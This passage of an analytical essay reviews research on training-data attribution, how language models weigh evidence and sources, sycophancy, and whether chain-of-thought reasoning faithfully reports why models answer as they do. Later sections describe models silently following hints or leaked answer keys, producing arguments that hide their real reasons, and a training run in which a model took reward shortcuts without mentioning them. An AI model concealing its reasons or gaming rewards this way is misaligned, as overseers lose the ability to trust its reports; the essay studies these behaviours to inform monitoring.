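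I think the term "indirect evidence" suits grammar better than it suits facts. Grammar depends on usage, so a sentence that uses "him" correctly is a small sample of what the rule describes. A sentence that mentions Buenos Aires can influence the model in a similar way while having almost no bearing on whether the city is the capital of Argentina.

An earlier paper, *ORCA* (Han and Tsvetkov, 2022), uses the word "evidence" in a way that can mislead. *ORCA* looks for "supporting data evidence", a very small set of pretraining examples that most improves a model's performance on a task when the model trains on them once more. In one task, the model judged film reviews by filling a gap with "good" or "bad", and the set relied heavily on examples in which the model had to fill in synonyms of those words. Such examples may well make the model better at the task, but an example that makes it more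 likely to write "good" gives no reason to believe that any particular film was good.

### Disagreement between methods

If different methods identified the same texts, there would be less reason to worry about the approximations behind each one. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods from four families, based respectively on gradients, the model's internal states, similarity in meaning as measured by a separate model, and word overlap. The word-overlap methods compute a score, whereas *OLMoTrace* (2025) looks for exact matches between an output and the training data. Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned seven models on five datasets each and used every method to score 1,000 training documents.

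Methods from different families agreed poorly. Rankings based on gradients had almost no correlation with rankings based on similarity in meaning. Schoenegger and Roth also took random pairs of documents and used one method's scores to predict which document another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was reliably above 75 per cent only when both methods came from the same family. Between families, it passed 65 per cent only when one method measured shared words and the other measured similarity in meaning.

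Even among gradient-based methods, adding the Hessian changed the rankings so much that they barely correlated with those of the simpler methods, although the pairwise predictions remained accurate. Accurate predictions show that two methods share information, but not necessarily that they agree. For each query, the predictor learns how the two sets of scores relate, and it could learn that a high score from one method means a low score from the other. It would then be accurate even if the methods ranked the documents in opposite orders.

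The study did not retrain any models to check which method was right, and it covered fine-tuning, where the datasets are far smaller than in pretraining. It still matters to anyone who wants to use these scores to settle a dispute, such as one over whose writing a model relied on. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone could try several methods and report the one that gives the answer they want.

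### When many texts contribute a little

Well-known facts are normally overdetermined in training data, as in the earlier case of two documents in a prompt. If a thousand training texts give Ulaanbaatar as the capital of Mongolia, removing any one of them would probably make no measurable difference to the model's answer, but removing all of them might well change it.

Adding up individual influence scores doesn't solve the problem. In the toy model with five 10s and five 0s, the formula predicts that removing one 10 lowers the weight by 0.5, so removing all five should lower it by 2.5. The weight actually falls by twice that, from 5 to 0, because the formula extrapolates from a tiny change and removing half the data is a large one. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) improved the estimates for groups in simple linear models by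 adding a second-order term. For a language model, someone would still have to decide which texts belong in the group.

Many weak sources can add up to strong evidence if they are independent. A thousand independent texts, each with a likelihood ratio of only 1.01, would have a combined ratio of 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. But training texts are seldom independent. A city with a lot of news produces thousands of datelines whether or not it is the capital, so the thousandth dateline adds almost nothing to the first few. A model that learned capitals from datelines would be very confident that Buenos Aires is the capital of Argentina and just as confident, wrongly, that Istanbul is the capital of Turkey.

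A keyword search for a text that states the answer is therefore a better way to check "Ulaanbaatar", even if that text had no measurable influence on the model's answer. Finding out why a model says "Istanbul" requires the texts that influenced it, probably examined in groups.

### Texts that teach a procedure

Ruis and colleagues also gave each of their models 40 reasoning questions, which involved sums such as (7 − 4) × 7, slopes of lines, and simple equations. The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 7.4 per cent of the smaller model's questions and none of the larger model's. Answers missing from the sample don't fully explain this, because for 13 of the 20 sums the researchers found documents that contained at least one step of the calculation but did not rank near the top.

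The documents that ranked highly often showed how to do the calculation. Code or formulas for finding a slope appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. One was a JavaScript function that divides the difference between two y-coordinates by the difference between the x-coordinates. Documents that influenced the answer to one slope question tended to influence the answers to the others, whereas answers to different factual questions mostly depended on different documents. Each document also usually contributed less to a reasoning answer than to a factual one.

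Ruis and colleagues consider whether the models instead relied on rare documents that contained the answers but were missing from the sample. They think this is unlikely because the steps that did appear in the sample had little influence, and because questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning mostly did not share influential documents. Their argument is convincing for simple sums, which are unlikely to depend on a few rare texts. The study doesn't cover other kinds of reasoning or the influence of fine-tuning.

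It is unclear whether a text that taught a model a procedure is evidence for a conclusion the model reaches with it. Suppose a model says that the line through (1, 2) and (3, 8) has a slope of 3. The JavaScript function mentions neither point, and without the coordinates in the question it makes 3 no more likely than 5. One could say that the function is evidence for a rule about slopes, and that the rule and the coordinates together are evidence for the answer.

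But we don't usually ask for evidence of that kind. In the earlier example of George Harrison's age, readers have to subtract one date from another, but they accept the encyclopedia paragraph as full support without a source on subtraction. If every conclusion needed a source for the rule behind it, applying that source would take another rule, which would need its own source, and so on without end. So a reasoner has to follow some rules without citing them. On this view, the coordinates are the model's reasons for answering 3, if it has reasons at all, and the function explains how it became able to use them. A person who works out a slope likewise bases her answer on the coordinates, even though a teacher taught her the method.

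The answer changes when the procedure contains a claim about the world. A formula that calculates a drug's dose from a patient's weight is also a procedure, but it could be wrong about the drug. A text that states the formula is therefore part of the evidence for the dose, and a doctor would be right to ask where the formula came from.

Procedural texts can also be evidence about the model. Discovering that a model had learned slopes mostly from code that swapped the two coordinates would give good reason to doubt all its answers about slopes. Learning that the code was correct would be a reason to trust them more. The code is evidence about the answer 3 in much the way a calibration certificate is evidence about a thermometer's reading.

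The extreme case is training data that isn't about any subject. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) trained language models on abstract, structured data before showing them ordinary language, code or mathematics, and found that this helped them learn from the ordinary data. Such data could affect a model's answer that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia, because the model might have learned that fact less well without it. But the data isn't evidence for the answer, because it doesn't make the answer any more likely to be true.

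## Testing whether models give evidence its proper weight

A model can use a piece of evidence and still give it the wrong weight. If a user mentions a rumour and the model treats it as certain, the rumour helped produce the answer but does not justify that much confidence. An input justifies an answer only if the answer depends on the input's content, the reliability of its source, and whether it adds anything to the other inputs. Changes in these must also shift the answer in the right direction and by about the right amount.

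Likelihood ratios provide a standard for how much weight a piece of evidence should get. Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and a report is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true. The report raises the odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75. A second, independent report of equal reliability raises them to 9 to 1, or 0.90. But once the first report exists, a copy of it is equally likely to appear whether the claim is true or false, so the copy leaves the probability at 0.75. An independent, equally reliable report that the claim is false would bring the 3 to 1 odds back to even.

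Deleting the first report can't show whether a model meets this standard, because the answer would change if the report had moved the model from 0.50 to 0.75, but also if it had moved the model to 0.55 or 0.99.

### Confidence with good and bad evidence

Kim, Kim and Thorne (*From Evidence to Belief*, 2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions on science, trivia and school mathematics, along with different kinds of evidence. They measured the models' confidence in three ways: the figure the model stated, the probability it assigned to its answer's tokens, and how consistently it gave the same answer over repeated attempts. The table gives GPT-3.5's stated confidence on the science questions.

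| Evidence in the prompt | Stated confidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 67.0% |
| The original supporting passage | 94.3% | 84.1% |
| About half of that passage | 92.8% | 77.0% |
| The passage plus sentences contradicting half of it | 94.5% | 84.7% |
| Only sentences that conflict with the passage | 82.7% | 57.2% |
| A passage about a different question | 71.4% | 53.0% |
| The right answer, reached by a guess or a vague memory | 83.5% | 85.4% |

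The supporting passage raised confidence, as it should, in all three subjects and on all three measures. A passage about a different question lowered both confidence and accuracy, though it should have affected neither. Passages from a different field did less harm, so the models may have treated a passage on a related subject as relevant to the question.

Adding contradictions to the supporting passage barely changed the model's confidence. It looks like the model failed to weigh them, but its response could be reasonable if it already knew enough to recognise which sentences were false.

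The results for conflicting evidence are harder to interpret. In mathematics, GPT-3.5's stated confidence rose from 74 to 93 per cent when it received a conflicting solution, although its accuracy fell from 8 to 2 per cent. The confidence figures are for whatever answer the model gave, and that answer could change with the evidence. If the model adopted the solution's wrong answer and had no reason to distrust it, the increase in confidence may have been justified. A cleaner test would choose one claim in advance and measure the probability the model assigns to it with and without the evidence.

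Kim and colleagues also compared strong and weak evidence for the same correct answer, such as an authoritative source and an anonymous post, or a controlled experiment and a witness's observation. Stronger evidence raised the models' stated confidence and made their repeated answers more consistent, but it did not reliably raise token probabilities. Whether a model appears to take reliability into account can depend on how researchers measure its confidence. Both models are old, so their specific failures may not apply to current models.

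### Reliable and unreliable sources

*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested 13 models on scenarios in which two sources disagreed. One source had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers asked each model which source had the better record and, in a separate conversation, which claim it would choose. They then swapped the records and asked again.

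| Model | Identified the better source | Change in choices after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 6.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 73.0 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0% | 88.3 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0 points |

All six models could identify the better source, but only some acted on it. Qwen3.5-27B also had near-perfect recognition, but its choices changed by less than 1 point when the records differed and by 44 points when only the order of the text differed.

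Zhang and colleagues don't score any of these choices as correct. But if there are only two possible answers and the records are a fair guide, a report from the better source has a likelihood ratio of 7 and a report from the other has a ratio of 1, so from even odds the better source's claim has a probability of 0.875. A model that always chose the more probable claim would therefore score 100 points, unless something else, such as the timing of the reports, outweighed the records. That score would not show that the model gave the records the right weight, because a shift in probability from 51 to 49 per cent can reverse a choice, as can a shift from 99 to 1 per cent.

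The weight given to the evidence also depended on the prompt. Restating the relevant facts raised the effect of the swap on Qwen3.5-27B from 1 to 26 points. Organising the facts by source and adding a general rule for weighing evidence raised it to 64. The records could evidently affect the model's answers, but they rarely did without these changes to the prompt.

Earlier research focused more on documents than on their sources. Wan and colleagues, in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), examined the relevance and style of evidence, but not its source. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, studied the source, using invented people, places and organisations so that the models had no memory of the facts. They gave 13 open models two tables that differed in one detail, such as a person's date of birth, and varied the source named above each table.

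The models generally gave the most weight to government agencies, followed by newspapers, and the least to private individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers. A civil registry is probably a better source than a stranger for a date of birth, but the same ranking would make less sense if the government had an interest in misleading people about the question.

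### Repeated and copied reports

Schuster and colleagues found that repetition could reverse this ranking. When a social media user's table appeared twice, all 13 models favoured it over a conflicting table from a government agency. On average, this shifted their probabilities by 30 percentage points. Attributing the two copies to different users shifted them by 34 points. But naming both users above a single copy shifted them by only 6 points, and the models kept favouring the government table.

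If the two users had checked the fact independently, their agreement should have counted for more than one user's table printed twice. The models responded mainly to the repetition of text. Telling them that repetition should not affect their choice helped, but usually not enough. Fine-tuning one small model and instructing it to consider credibility reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79 per cent while preserving most of its original preferences among sources. All of these models had to choose immediately, so the results may not apply to models that reason first.

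*How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) reports that including up to five copies of a document mostly had no effect on whether answers were correct. This is consistent with the previous result, because when a prompt contains only one document, its copies have no conflicting document to outnumber. Correctness also reveals little about a model's confidence. In the opening example, a model that mistook five copies for five independent reports would raise its probability from 0.75 to 0.996 but give the same answer.

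Two reports can also be partly independent, as when two journalists interview the same witness but take separate notes. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) tested how models weigh such reports. Each of their 2,976 cases had a hidden yes-or-no fact and two sources that each produced three reports. Every report had a 65 per cent chance of being right. The researchers varied how strongly the errors in a source's three reports were correlated, from 0 (independent) to 1 (copies). The prompt explained all of this, so each case had an exact correct probability.

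The table shows the weight that three agreeing reports from one source should have, measured in independent reports. The probabilities follow from these weights if the fact starts at even odds and there is no other evidence.

| Correlation | Correct weight | Correct probability | Weight given by Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 86% | 3.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% | 2.64 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% | 2.18 |
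| 1 | 1.00 | 65% | 2.91 |

Haiku counted three copies as almost three independent reports, which would make it about 86 per cent confident when it should be 65 per cent. GPT-6 Luna stayed too close to the starting probability. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol matched the correct weights almost exactly at the two intermediate levels. These two models reasoned before answering and the other two had reasoning turned off, so the difference may come from the settings as much as from the models.

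Developers often tell models to count each source only once. Shao and colleagues found that this instruction made Opus and Sol less accurate when reports from the same source were independent. Both models followed it in all 744 such cases and discarded useful evidence, typically missing the correct probability by about 21 percentage points. The instruction also made Haiku less accurate in these cases, but more accurate when the reports were copies. A model's compliance with a rule about evidence is therefore a poor measure of how well it weighs evidence.

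The experiment tests whether models can use a stated correlation. Real documents seldom state one, so models would have to detect the dependence themselves, which the experiment doesn't test. The prompts in Zhang and colleagues' scenarios described where each report came from but gave no formula. Adding a second speaker who relayed the same observation changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by only 6 points, compared with 59 points when that speaker had a separate observation. This difference is in the right direction, but we again can't tell from the choices whether its size was right.

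### A user's opinion

A user's opinion can be good evidence, so a model that changes its answer after hearing one isn't necessarily flattering the user. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) try to separate flattery from a reasonable response to evidence by asking a model for a probability under three conditions. In the first, nobody gives an opinion; in the second, an unnamed person predicts the outcome; in the third, the user makes the same prediction. If the model's estimates were 60, 65 and 80 per cent (invented figures), 5 points of the increase would come from the prediction itself and another 15 from the fact that the user made it.

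Atwell and colleagues found that users' opinions shifted models' estimates too far across several models and three tasks, including moral judgments and predicting how conversations would end. They also tested whether each model's estimates were consistent with one another. For example, if a model gives an outcome a 50 per cent chance, and rates some evidence as three times as likely if the outcome occurs as if it doesn't, it should raise its estimate to 75 per cent after seeing the evidence. Deference to the user mostly increased errors in models that already reacted too strongly to evidence. Deference can bring a model that reacts too weakly closer to the right figure, though for a bad reason.

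The comparison with an unnamed person assumes that the user is no better informed. Someone asking how her own negotiation will end may well know more than a stranger, so her opinion should then count for more. An experimenter could control for this by stating what each person knows. A model can also pass the consistency test while misjudging how strong the evidence is.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes factual sycophancy as giving a user's belief more weight than it deserves as evidence. It finds that reducing sycophancy without deciding what the right weight is makes models less responsive to context in general. Training a model to ignore users' opinions would not solve the problem, because the model might also pay less attention to a user who says that her car is blue. Tests of sycophancy should therefore include cases in which the user is right and has good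 reason to know.

### When the prompt contradicts memory

Earlier studies reached different results on how models handle a document that contradicts what they learned in training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) cites a 2021 study in which models kept their original answers about 47 per cent of the time, and a 2024 study in which they followed the document about 96 per cent of the time. The proposed explanation is that the documents differed in quality. The 2021 study replaced names in existing passages, whose other details still fitted the original answer, while the 2024 study used fluent new passages. Jeripity Venkata did not test this explanation directly.

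The new experiments instead compared three situations. In the first, the model received a false document with no reminder of its own answer. In the second, it received the document after giving its answer earlier in the conversation. In the third, it received explicit instructions about which source to use. Each document was one sentence that gave a wrong answer, such as the wrong director of a film. The table shows how often five models followed the document.

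| Model | Document alone | After answering, obscure facts | After answering, well-known facts | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |

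Wikipedia page views served as a stand-in for how often a fact had appeared in training. Models were less likely to abandon their own answers when the fact was well known, although the difference for Gemini was small. This difference is in the right direction if models recall common facts more reliably than rare ones.

The size of the effect is harder to judge, because following a false document can be reasonable. Suppose, with invented figures, that documents name the right director 90 per cent of the time and any particular wrong director 1 per cent of the time. If a document contradicts the name the model remembers, the likelihood ratio is 90 in favour of the new name. Suppose also that these two names are the only candidates. If the model initially gives the remembered name a probability of 95 per cent, it should switch to the new name, with odds of nearly 5 to 1 in that name's favour.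 If it starts at 99.9 per cent, it should keep the remembered name, with odds of about 11 to 1. To judge whether a model gave a document too much weight, a researcher would need to know the model's initial probability and how reliable it had reason to consider such documents.

In practice, retrieved documents can also lead models to replace correct answers from memory with wrong ones. In *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models chemistry questions, first without documents and then with a system that could search up to five times. On average, 6.7 per cent of the answers that had been right from memory were wrong after searching. The rate ranged from 2.7 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 14.1 per cent for Mistral Large.

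Searching still helped much more than it hurt, raising average accuracy from 37 to 81 per cent. Even Mistral Large lost a correct answer on only about 5 per cent of all the questions, and its overall accuracy rose by 43 points. A model that weighed evidence perfectly would also lose some correct answers, because good sources are sometimes wrong. Other losses may have been due to chance, if the original answer was a lucky guess. Astaraki and colleagues suggest that some models defer too readily to supplied text, or that an early irrelevant result sends the search in the wrong direction, but these are only hypotheses.

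### Error or obedience

Whether a model is wrong to follow a false document depends on what the user asked for. When Jeripity Venkata gave five models the same false sentences and told them to answer only from the document, all five followed it essentially every time, which was correct even though the sentences were false. When the models were told to use their own knowledge, following the document was an error, but DeepSeek still did so 71 per cent of the time.

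A prompt that places a one-sentence document before a bare question doesn't make clear whether the user wants to know what the document implies or what is true. The first column of the table is therefore weak evidence of what the models would judge to be true. Gemini, for instance, nearly always followed the document by default but mostly resisted it when told to use its own knowledge. Jeripity Venkata concludes that Gemini defers to documents as a default policy but can do otherwise.

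A researcher can remove the ambiguity by asking for two answers, one according to the document and one based on all the information available to the model. Asking how probable the document's claim is would also help, because a model can report a claim and still assign it a low probability.

### Do norms of rationality apply to models?

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) ask whether norms of rationality apply to language models. They focus on coherence norms, such as the requirement not to believe both a claim and its negation. They argue that these norms apply only to a system with beliefs, and that a belief is a state that is supposed to be true. A model trained only to predict text has no beliefs in this sense, even if it represents the world, because its internal states do their job whenever they help predict the text, whether or not they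 are true. Further training that rewards truthfulness can give those states the aim of being true. Contradictory beliefs would then defeat that aim, since they can't all be true.

Coherence also applies to degrees of belief. Hofweber and colleagues propose measuring a model's credence, or strength of belief, in a claim by asking whether it is true:

credence = P(assent) / [P(assent) + P(dissent)]

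Assent includes "yes", "sure" and similar replies. If the probability of assent is 0.6, of dissent 0.2 and of an evasive reply 0.2, the credence is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75.

The argument for making credences coherent is that incoherent ones are needlessly inaccurate. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 that it will rain and 0.5 that it won't, which add up to more than 1. One can measure its error by adding the squared distances of the two credences from the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). The error is 0.34 if it rains and 0.74 if it doesn't. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 would give errors of 0.32 and 0.72, so they are more accurate either way. The philosopher James Joyce proved that any incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that is more accurate in every case.

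Hofweber and colleagues don't think the norm of Bayesian updating applies to present models, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for a system without perception. But users' testimony and tool results are plausible candidates. The tests in this section compare the probabilities that the same model gives with and without a report in the prompt. A mismatch could therefore count as incoherence between the model's conditional credences, even if its beliefs don't change over time. Users can also want accurate probabilities from a system without holding it to norms of rationality.

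A version of the obedience problem also arises in training. If a model contradicts itself, it may have failed to be coherent, or it may have correctly learned from text that contradicts itself. Hofweber and colleagues propose separating these explanations by training a new model on text whose coherence researchers control. They report that such a model's probabilities appear to track how incoherent its training data is, and they take this as a sign that rational norms have some effect. But a model that merely reproduced its training data would show the same pattern.

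## What models say about the reasons for their answers

Researchers can rerun a model many times with altered evidence, but most users see a single answer. Users can read the reasoning the model wrote before answering, or ask the model why it gave that answer. To test whether these explanations are accurate, researchers add something to the prompt that changes the answer and check whether the model mentions it.

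### Reasoning, explanations and reports

Many models now write a long passage of reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This passage becomes part of the model's input, so it can help produce the answer. It accurately describes how the model reached the answer only if it did help and if it includes whatever decided the answer. A passage can help produce the answer but leave out a deciding factor. For example, a model might lean towards option C because of a remark in the prompt, write an argument for C that never mentions the remark, and then choose C because of that argument.

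When a model explains an answer after giving it, as ChatGPT did in its paragraphs about the Velvet Underground, the explanation can't have produced the answer. It can still be accurate if the model recovers what influenced the answer. A citation added at the end of a sentence is a short explanation of this kind.

In a direct report, the model answers a narrower question, such as whether a particular document affected its answer. If no other source would have been enough to produce the same answer, deleting the document shows whether the report is right. The test also needs cases in which the document made no difference, because a model that always says "yes" will be right in all the others.

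### The hint experiment

Turpin and colleagues introduced the standard test of written reasoning in 2023. They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert. The models' answers shifted, but their reasoning never mentioned the features (Young, *Lie to Me*, 2026). Yanda Chen and colleagues extended the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to Young, when a hint had changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

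Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint:

1. Ask the question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Choose a wrong option at random and ask again with a hint pointing to it, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep the case only if the model changes its answer to the hinted option.
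4. Have another language model judge whether the reasoning from the second run acknowledges the hint.

The models switched to the hinted option in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of them. The table gives the judge's results for six models, along with a rougher count of how often words associated with the hint appeared in the reasoning and in the final answer.

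| Model | Reasoning acknowledges the hint | Hint words in the reasoning | Hint words in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 89.6% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

DeepSeek-R1's rate is nearly twice the rate reported in 2025. Young suggests that more explicit hints, more lenient judging, and changes to the model may explain the difference. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

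A user who sees only the final answer usually learns much less about the hint than one who also sees the reasoning. Young calls this suppression, but the models were instructed to select exactly one option, and a short reply leaves out most of the reasoning, not just the hint.

The experiment also has no control for changed answers that the hint's content did not cause. Adding almost any sentence to a prompt can change the answer to a hard question. Suppose a hint moves 20 answers in 100 to the option it suggests, and an irrelevant sentence would have moved 4 to that option. Then in roughly 4 of the 20 cases, reasoning that doesn't credit the hint may be accurate.

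### Newer models and harder hints

Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) used this control in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, which tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They gave each model 60 graduate-level science questions that it had answered correctly in at least two of four attempts, and added a hint giving a wrong answer in a tag beside each question. They measured how often the model gave the hinted answer without acknowledging the hint, and subtracted how often it gave that answer with no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120B to 38 points for GPT-5.5. These figures are shares of all the questions, whereas Young's rates are shares of the switched answers.

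In a second condition, the model had to calculate which answer the hint gave. With A standing for 0, B for 1 and so on, one hint gave the answer as (X + D) mod 4. X is 23 and D is 3, and dividing their sum by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which stands for option C. Emmons and colleagues had argued in 2025 that if a model can't do such a calculation without writing it down, its reasoning will show when it follows the hint. The results mostly support this. Silent following fell close to the no-hint level for most models, and GPT-5.5's excess over that level fell from 38 points to 5. Claude Opus 4.8 often followed the harder hints, but it nearly always wrote out the calculation.

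The judge for these hints checked only whether the calculation appeared in the reasoning, so a model could pass without stating that it had relied on the result. A reader would still see that it had decoded the hint. The protection against hidden use of hints also depends on the model. Most of the models needed to write out their working to multiply large numbers, but doing so raised Opus 4.8's accuracy by at most 12 points. If future models can do more without writing out their working, they will be able to follow more hints without revealing it.

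Dhoot and colleagues also tested four training stages of OLMo-3, an open model, with simple hints. After training on example answers, the model followed 19 per cent of the hints, and its output often described giving in to the hint, as in "I'll go with B, but I'm not sure why". After further training on pairs of answers in which one was marked as better, it followed 15 per cent but more often produced an argument for the hinted answer and presented it as its own. The share of followed hints that it concealed rose from 43 to 57 per cent, after correcting for chance. The test covered only one family of models, so other training methods may have different effects.

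Hints can also come from documents and tools. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models by giving them information about a user's preferences, for example that she was liberal or conservative, before asking about matters such as a county's vote on resettling refugees. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. When an answer matched the preference, every model was less likely to write that it was tailoring the answer if the text came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points depending on the model. Models also disclosed less when they had to infer the preference from emails or browsing history.

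Some of these matches may be coincidences. The researchers counted only answers in which the model took a stance with the cue but was uncommitted without it, and 43 to 58 per cent of those answers matched the preference. Each scenario appeared with both preferences, so a model that took sides at random would match about half the time. If text from tools had less influence, more of its matches would be coincidences, which could explain part of the gap.

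### What each hint gives the model

A model's failure to mention a hint can mean different things, because hints differ in their value as evidence. An expert's opinion can be strong enough evidence to justify changing an answer, so a model that switches to the option a professor favors may be acting reasonably. But the professor's opinion is then the reason for the switch, and if the model gives only reasons from physics, a reader who knows that the professor is unreliable can't make allowance for that.

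The professor in the experiment is invented and her option is always wrong, so the hint is not evidence for that option, but the model cannot know this. The experiment therefore tests whether a model discloses its reasons, and provides little evidence about whether the model was right to accept them.

A leaked answer key is usually stronger evidence than an expert's opinion, because keys are seldom wrong. But it doesn't explain why an answer is correct, and a person taking a test isn't supposed to use it. A hint about what an automatic grader expects also gives the model a reason to write an answer it doesn't believe is correct, since that answer will earn the mark. A model that uses either hint without saying so can be hiding that it broke a rule, as well as leaving out a reason for its answer.

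One of Young's hints moves the chosen option to the top of the list, which gives the model no reason to pick it. A model that picks it because of its position is biased, and would have to detect that bias in itself to explain its answer accurately. If it doesn't mention the position, it hasn't left out a premise, because the position was never one. Some visual cues are better evidence for an answer than they appear to be. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, placed black squares beside the right answers in four worked examples, then beside an option in the real question that the model had not originally chosen. A model that noticed the pattern could give it as a reason for choosing the marked option.

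Young's rates for the other five hints come from two checks. In the stricter one, a judge assessed whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The looser one first searched for phrases such as "the professor believes", and used judges only if it found none.

| Hint | What it offers | Stricter check | Looser check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own earlier answer | Testimony from the same weights | 35.5% | 68.6% |
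| A professor's opinion | Expert testimony | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | A copy of the key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer a grader expects | A way to earn the mark | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | A copy of the key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The models' reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor's opinion, but the judge found that the reasoning depended on it only about half the time. Much of what seems like silence about the opinion is therefore a failure to say how much it influenced the answer. The models were most open about the key obtained without permission, perhaps partly because that hint included an instruction to use it.

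Young also cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent. It is harder to tell whether the model needed a helpful hint, because it might have reached the same answer without one.

### Incomplete or untrue?

Zaman and Srivastava object that the hint experiment counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A few paragraphs cannot describe everything a large network computes, so an explanation may omit the hint even though what it does include helped produce the answer. They tested three small models with three kinds of hint, and in every setting the standard test labelled at least 80 per cent of the cases unfaithful. They then applied other tests to those cases.

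One test replaced the whole passage with three dots. In many settings this changed the answer more than 20 per cent of the time, and in one setting 60 per cent of the time, so the reasoning had mattered in those cases. Another test separated the hint's effect through the reasoning from its direct effect. Let x be the question, xₕ the question with the hint, c the reasoning written without the hint, and cₕ the reasoning written with it. With p for the probability of the hinted answer,

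effect through the reasoning = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

For instance, a model might give the hinted answer a probability of 10 per cent after its original reasoning, and 40 per cent after the reasoning written with the hint, once the hint itself is removed from the prompt. The effect through the reasoning is then 30 percentage points. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Zaman and Srivastava found this effect in all three models, even when the reasoning did not mention the professor.

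This is a good reply to the claim that the reasoning has no effect on the answer. It is a weaker reply to the claim that the reasoning misleads, because an argument invented to reach the professor's option could also have a large effect on the answer. The reader would see the argument but not why the model produced it.

Zaman and Srivastava also generated many passages for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of 16 would acknowledge the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the chance was close to 90 per cent for the small model Gemma-3-4b. They take this as a sign that single passages are often just incomplete. But if each passage independently had only a 13 per cent chance of acknowledging the hint, the chance for 16 would be 89 per cent. They also point out that the chance barely rose with more passages when the hint was metadata or black squares, and argue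 that random disclosure would have made it rise for those hints too. But it would also barely rise if the rate of disclosure were very low. If one passage in a thousand acknowledged the hint, the chance for 16 would be 1.6 per cent. Users normally read one passage, so the rate for a single passage matters more to them.

The automatic judge in this study was poor at recognising acknowledgements. Only 36 per cent of those it reported were real, and it found only 31 per cent of the real ones. The researchers repeated two of their tests on passages containing no words from the hint and reached the same conclusions.

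### A penalty on written reasoning

Developers can make written reasoning less informative by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that penalised the model for taking shortcuts, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. The penalty also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. The model then wrote about shortcuts 61 per cent less often, and the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

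The run was small and did not produce any released model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), adds that signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent during the run. If shortcuts themselves rose by that much, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The 61 per cent fall in the language therefore overstates the decline in the shortcuts the model mentioned.

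In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. The penalty therefore probably caused the change in the other run, although with only two runs the difference could still be due to chance.

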